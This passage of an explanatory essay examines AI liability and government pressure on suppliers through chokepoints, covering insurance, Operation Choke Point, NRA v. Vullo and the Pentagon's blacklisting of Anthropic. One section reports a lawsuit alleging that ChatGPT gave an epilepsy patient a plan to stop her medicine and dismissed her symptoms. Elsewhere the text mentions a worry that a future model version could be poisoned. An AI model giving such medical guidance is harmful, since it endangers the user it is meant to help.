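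Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. Its expected cost is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the actual cost will be between about $8 million and $12 million in 19 years out of 20. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and one fault affects them together, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. It needs far more capital to survive that loss, and will either charge for that capital or refuse to provide cover.

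American reactor owners deal with a similar problem by promising to contribute to a shared pool after an accident. AI developers could form such a pool, but there are far fewer leading developers than reactors, and a fault that several models share could hit many members at once. Insurers also have decades of records on reactors but very few on chatbots, so they would struggle to set premiums that reward safer companies.

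### Proof, delay and missing defendants

Bowen Wan's case is similar to the pharmacy example, except that she used ChatGPT directly. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that the chatbot first recommended medical supervision but then gave her a plan to stop her medicine in about 25 days, and dismissed her symptoms when she described them. She died in February. The medical examiner found that she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found little of the medicine in her blood. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that neither fact establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible.

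People with epilepsy can die in this way even when they take their medicine. Where the evidence is statistical, a simple calculation gives the chance that stopping the medicine caused a death:

chance = 1 − 1 / R

R is the risk without the medicine divided by the risk with it. If the risk triples, the chance is 67 percent, and a court using the "more likely than not" standard can find for the family. If the risk rises by half, the chance is 33 percent and the claim fails. The family must also show that she would have kept taking the medicine if the chatbot had answered differently.

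It is easier to argue that OpenAI could have done more. Its published rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers say this proves that the company knew how to build a firm limit (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). The difference between the two rules helps to show a defect or carelessness, but not causation.

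Wan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT the day after her estimated death. Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. OpenAI had therefore removed the model in both cases from ChatGPT before any jury could consider it. A verdict may still influence later models, though a developer can claim that the fault belonged to an old one. Curl and Rozenshtein add that slow and expensive lawsuits work badly for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and for harms too small for each victim to justify hiring one.

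Some defendants are out of reach. An American court can order a developer in Shenzhen to pay, but if the developer has no assets in the United States, the victim will probably need a Chinese court to collect the money. The European directive deals with this by making the importer or the foreign company's European representative liable as well. But when someone signs up directly on a foreign website, there may be no importer or representative.

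Another gap is that the directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, so that volunteers who share code don't risk bankruptcy. If the pharmacy builds its assistant on such a model, the customer can still sue the pharmacy, which must bear the whole cost. It is less certain whether the exemption protects a large company that gives its weights away but earns money from related cloud services. A patient who downloads a volunteer's model and runs it at home may have nobody to sue.

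## What goes wrong when a chokepoint is misused?

A business that loses its bank account after an official speaks privately to the bank may have nobody to sue, like a person harmed by a volunteer's AI model. The bank often doesn't have to explain its decision, and the business may never hear about the conversation. Governments like to act through intermediaries because this is fast and hard to escape, but the same qualities make it tempting to do so against people who have broken no law.

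### Watching and cutting off

Many writers on globalisation expected it to spread power among countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued that it often concentrates power because of the way networks grow. A new bank or website usually gains most by connecting to a member that already has many connections. In the simplest model, the chance that a newcomer connects to member i is

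chance = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

where k is each member's number of links. A member with 50 links is ten times as likely to get the next one as a member with five, so early leads tend to last.

A state with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both have happened with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries banks' messages about international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions that Washington had pressed for. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage, which means a state may get what it wants just by threatening to act.

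In AI, a state can learn the most through the developer of a hosted model, because the developer holds its users' conversations. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. The June 2026 directive showed that the US government can also cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model. A German ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids both risks.

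A state cannot fully use a chokepoint both to watch customers and to cut them off, because it can no longer watch the ones it has cut off. Egan and Heim used this reasoning when they advised against banning Chinese companies from American clouds.

### Operation Choke Point

The US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of people's bank accounts. Its main targets included online payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors instead of pursuing each merchant.

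The first case was the kind the programme was designed for. Prosecutors alleged that Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina had ignored signs of fraud and let a payment processor withdraw about $2.4 billion from consumers' accounts in return for about $850,000 in fees. The bank settled for $1.2 million in January 2014.

Lawful businesses complained that banks were dropping them too. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high risk. The list included get-rich-quick schemes but also lawful sellers of firearms, tobacco and rare coins. Even without an order, a bank could have a financial reason to drop a merchant on the list. Suppose a gun shop's account earns the bank $2,000 a year and carries a 1 percent chance of an investigation that would cost $1 million. The expected cost is $10,000,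 so the bank closes the account even if it believes the shop is honest.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this the government intended. In 2014, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published internal Justice Department documents. In one memo, the department's lawyers recognised that banks might drop legitimate lenders, but left it to the lenders to persuade the banks otherwise. The department's ethics office found in 2015 that the lawyers had been pursuing fraud, and the FDIC's inspector general called the FDIC's role in the operation inconsequential. However, when the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had broken its policies in their treatment of such lenders.

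No one has a reliable count of the lawful businesses that lost accounts because of the operation, and banks close accounts for many other reasons. The evidence that some officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders is stronger than the evidence that the government planned to shut down the gun trade. But a gun dealer could reasonably have feared losing its account even if no such plan existed.

The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise a bank's choice of customers.

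### What officials may not threaten

The Supreme Court has limited this kind of pressure, but only where officials use it against speech. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018. She urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. According to ABA Journal, she raised various violations of insurance law with Lloyd's of London in a private meeting, and Lloyd's later told its members to end their NRA contracts. The NRA alleged that she had offered to be lenient about the unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

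Some of the violations were real, including an NRA insurance scheme that covered intentional crimes. But the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2024 that the NRA had a plausible case. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten enforcement to make Lloyd's punish the NRA for its views. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo* quotes the rule that an official "cannot coerce a private party to punish or suppress disfavored speech on her behalf". Courts tell persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

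The ruling came at an early stage of the case, so it did not establish that Vullo had done what the NRA alleged. In 2025 a lower court gave her immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Vullo would probably bar an official from threatening a cloud provider with an investigation unless it dropped an AI developer who had criticised the government. It protects a developer less if the official objects to what the developer's model can do. It would not have helped most payday lenders, since lending money is not speech. A developer also has to find out about a threat before challenging it, and the threat may have been made in a phone call.

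### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened Anthropic in public. Its intelligence and defence staff had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

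The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

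On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

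On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have made every defence contractor help enforce the ban. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two laws, section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

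The department argued that a supplier with its own views about war might change a model in ways that made it fail during an operation. It also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone for permission whenever they needed an exception to the two restrictions. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that accountable officials should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

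This argument has some force, but the department had little evidence against Anthropic itself. It gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or switch off a Claude model once the model was running on Pentagon systems. The government then stopped relying on the danger of such interference and argued that a future version might be poisoned, although the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

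Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws use different words.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
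| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| Position in early December 2026 | Struck down | In force |

The appeals court held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. It said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or hostile, like the words around it in the law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

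The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Rita Lin, in California, noted that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" in his announcement and that the memo listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it. She cited Vullo for the point that officials can suppress speech by attacking a company's business relationships. The appeals court replied that the department had tolerated years of public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. That is a good explanation for ending a contract, but a poor one for telling a company that makes army boots to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

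In court, the Justice Department retreated from the wider ban and said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but its reported valuation also rose above $900 billion. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in either court.

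On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three other rulings that favoured the executive. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

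### What it costs to depend less on American suppliers

If the US government can treat an American company this way, foreign customers have reason to worry about their own access. European officials had a warning in 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

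In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's permission. Storing the data in Europe does not solve this problem if an American company controls it.

| Response | Example | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate European cloud with an American owner | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, with €7.8 billion of planned investment | The parent company must obey American orders |
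| A European company running American software | S3NS, which the French company Thales controls and which uses Google's technology | Google supplies the updates |
| Open-source office software | The German state of Schleswig-Holstein | Staff still exchange files with people who use Microsoft's |
| A publicly funded open-weight model | Switzerland's Apertus | The developers trained it on Nvidia chips |
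| Publicly supported data centres | The EU's plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", with €20 billion of investment | They will probably need American chips |

Replacing office software can be cheap. Schleswig-Holstein expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and save more than €15 million a year in licence fees. Replacing a leading AI model is much harder. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took

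6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which came out two months earlier, is about 80 times as much. A Swiss hospital can rely on continued access to Apertus, but for difficult work it will probably get worse answers than an American model would give.

No European government can soon replace every layer from the chip upwards, and trying would take money from other public services. It may be more useful to make switching easier. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans fees for moving data to another cloud provider. An agency could keep a tested open-weight model ready in case it loses access to the better hosted model. Europe also has some bargaining power, since every advanced AI chip depends on ASML's machines.

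### Enforcers that compete with the firms they police

Even well-intentioned rules can strengthen the larger companies that enforce them, because checking customers has a large fixed cost. If a compliance department costs €5 million a year, a cloud provider with revenue of €10 billion spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of €10 million spends half. The smaller company has to sell itself, leave the market or ignore the rule.

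Europe's privacy law offers some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that websites share visitors' data with. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies, and concentration among them rose by 17 percent because websites tended to keep the largest ones. Most of this effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid the most attention. Rules for cloud providers might have a more lasting effect, since a new provider has to build data centres as well as pass the checks.

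Officials may also come to prefer a concentrated market, because ten companies are easier to supervise than a thousand. Barnett makes a respectable safety argument for keeping chip production concentrated, but Nvidia could use it to keep out competitors.

The largest cloud providers also have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make their own models and rent compute to rival developers. A provider that has to report large training runs would learn when a rival had started one and how big it was. It could also delay a competing product by suspending the rival's account for two weeks over a suspected violation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the suspicion was genuine.

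Amazon had conflicting interests when it reported on Fable 5. Its Nova models compete with Anthropic's, but as an investor and supplier it also stood to lose from the shutdown that followed its researchers' findings. No public evidence suggests that the researchers acted out of rivalry. But a less scrupulous competitor could send the government a similar report, and officials would need a way to check it before acting.

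A rule could bar providers from using what they learn about a customer to compete with it. Amazon made a similar promise to the European Commission in 2022, agreeing not to use private data about the independent sellers in its online shop to help its own retail business. A stronger rule would require reports on rival developers to go to an outside auditor and never to the provider's own managers.

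### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | How it might have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A law that lists the grounds for cutting someone off | Gun dealers would have known that their trade alone was not a reason to lose an account | Courts may read a vague word broadly |
| Notice and a right to appeal | Anthropic could have corrected the memo's claims about its access before the designation | A warning gives real wrongdoers time to move |
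| Independent review | Someone outside the Pentagon could have asked for better evidence | Reviewers often defer to officials on national security |
| A utility-style duty to serve | Lawful merchants could have kept their accounts | Suppliers find it harder to refuse a suspicious customer |

Anthropic's two cases show how much a law's wording matters. The facts were the same, but the law that used the word "subvert" protected the company and the one that used "manipulate" did not. A narrower law could require evidence that a supplier had secretly changed a product or planned to, so that it would not cover restrictions the supplier openly wrote into its contract.

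An appeal does little good if it takes too long. Anthropic got a temporary court order 23 days after its designation, which is fast for an American lawsuit. The payday lenders waited almost five years for their settlement, and the NRA waited six years for the Supreme Court to rule on whether its case could go ahead.

Officials sometimes have a good reason to act before a hearing. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data off Microsoft's cloud within days of the first newspaper article, and a formal warning would have given it the same chance. British surveillance law offers one way to combine speed with review. A minister can issue certain urgent warrants immediately, but they lapse unless a judicial commissioner approves them within three working days. A similar rule for AI would have required the government to justify the June 2026 directive to an outsider within days. The reviewer would need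 technical staff who could test a jailbreak.

The duty to serve comes from the law on railways, telephones and electricity. A utility must accept every customer on reasonable, equal terms and can disconnect them only for limited reasons, such as unpaid bills. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* favours such rules for the concentrated layers of AI. They would suit cloud computing fairly well, since customers need it continuously and have few large suppliers to choose from. But the developer of a model like Mythos 5 has good reason to choose who can use it, so a duty to serve fits such a model badly.

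This duty conflicts with using the same companies as gatekeepers, because a bank that must accept everyone cannot turn away people who look suspicious. The law can allow for both by listing the grounds for refusal and requiring the company to state which one applies. Companies would then have less freedom to act on a hunch, which is sometimes how they catch fraud.

### The power that private companies already have

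A government that never used chokepoints would leave the decisions to the companies that control them. Card firms made Civitai ban all images of real people, including lawful ones, without a vote or a court order. OpenAI can stop serving Cursor because the owner of a competitor bought Cursor. The First Amendment restrains officials like Vullo and Hegseth but not companies like Visa, and users who lose an account often get no explanation or real appeal. Rules on when a company must refuse a customer could also protect customers from being refused without good reason.

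The Pentagon's supporters make a version of this argument about Anthropic. If one company refuses to let the military use its model in autonomous weapons, the military can buy another. If every leading developer refused, a few executives would in effect decide how the country fights. But if the government can ruin any supplier that refuses, it takes the decision from the executives without giving it to the public. Congress could pass a law on when a weapon may kill without a human decision and how far AI may be used to watch Americans. Anthropic would then have less reason to put its own limits in a contract, and the Pentagon less reason to call those limits a veto.
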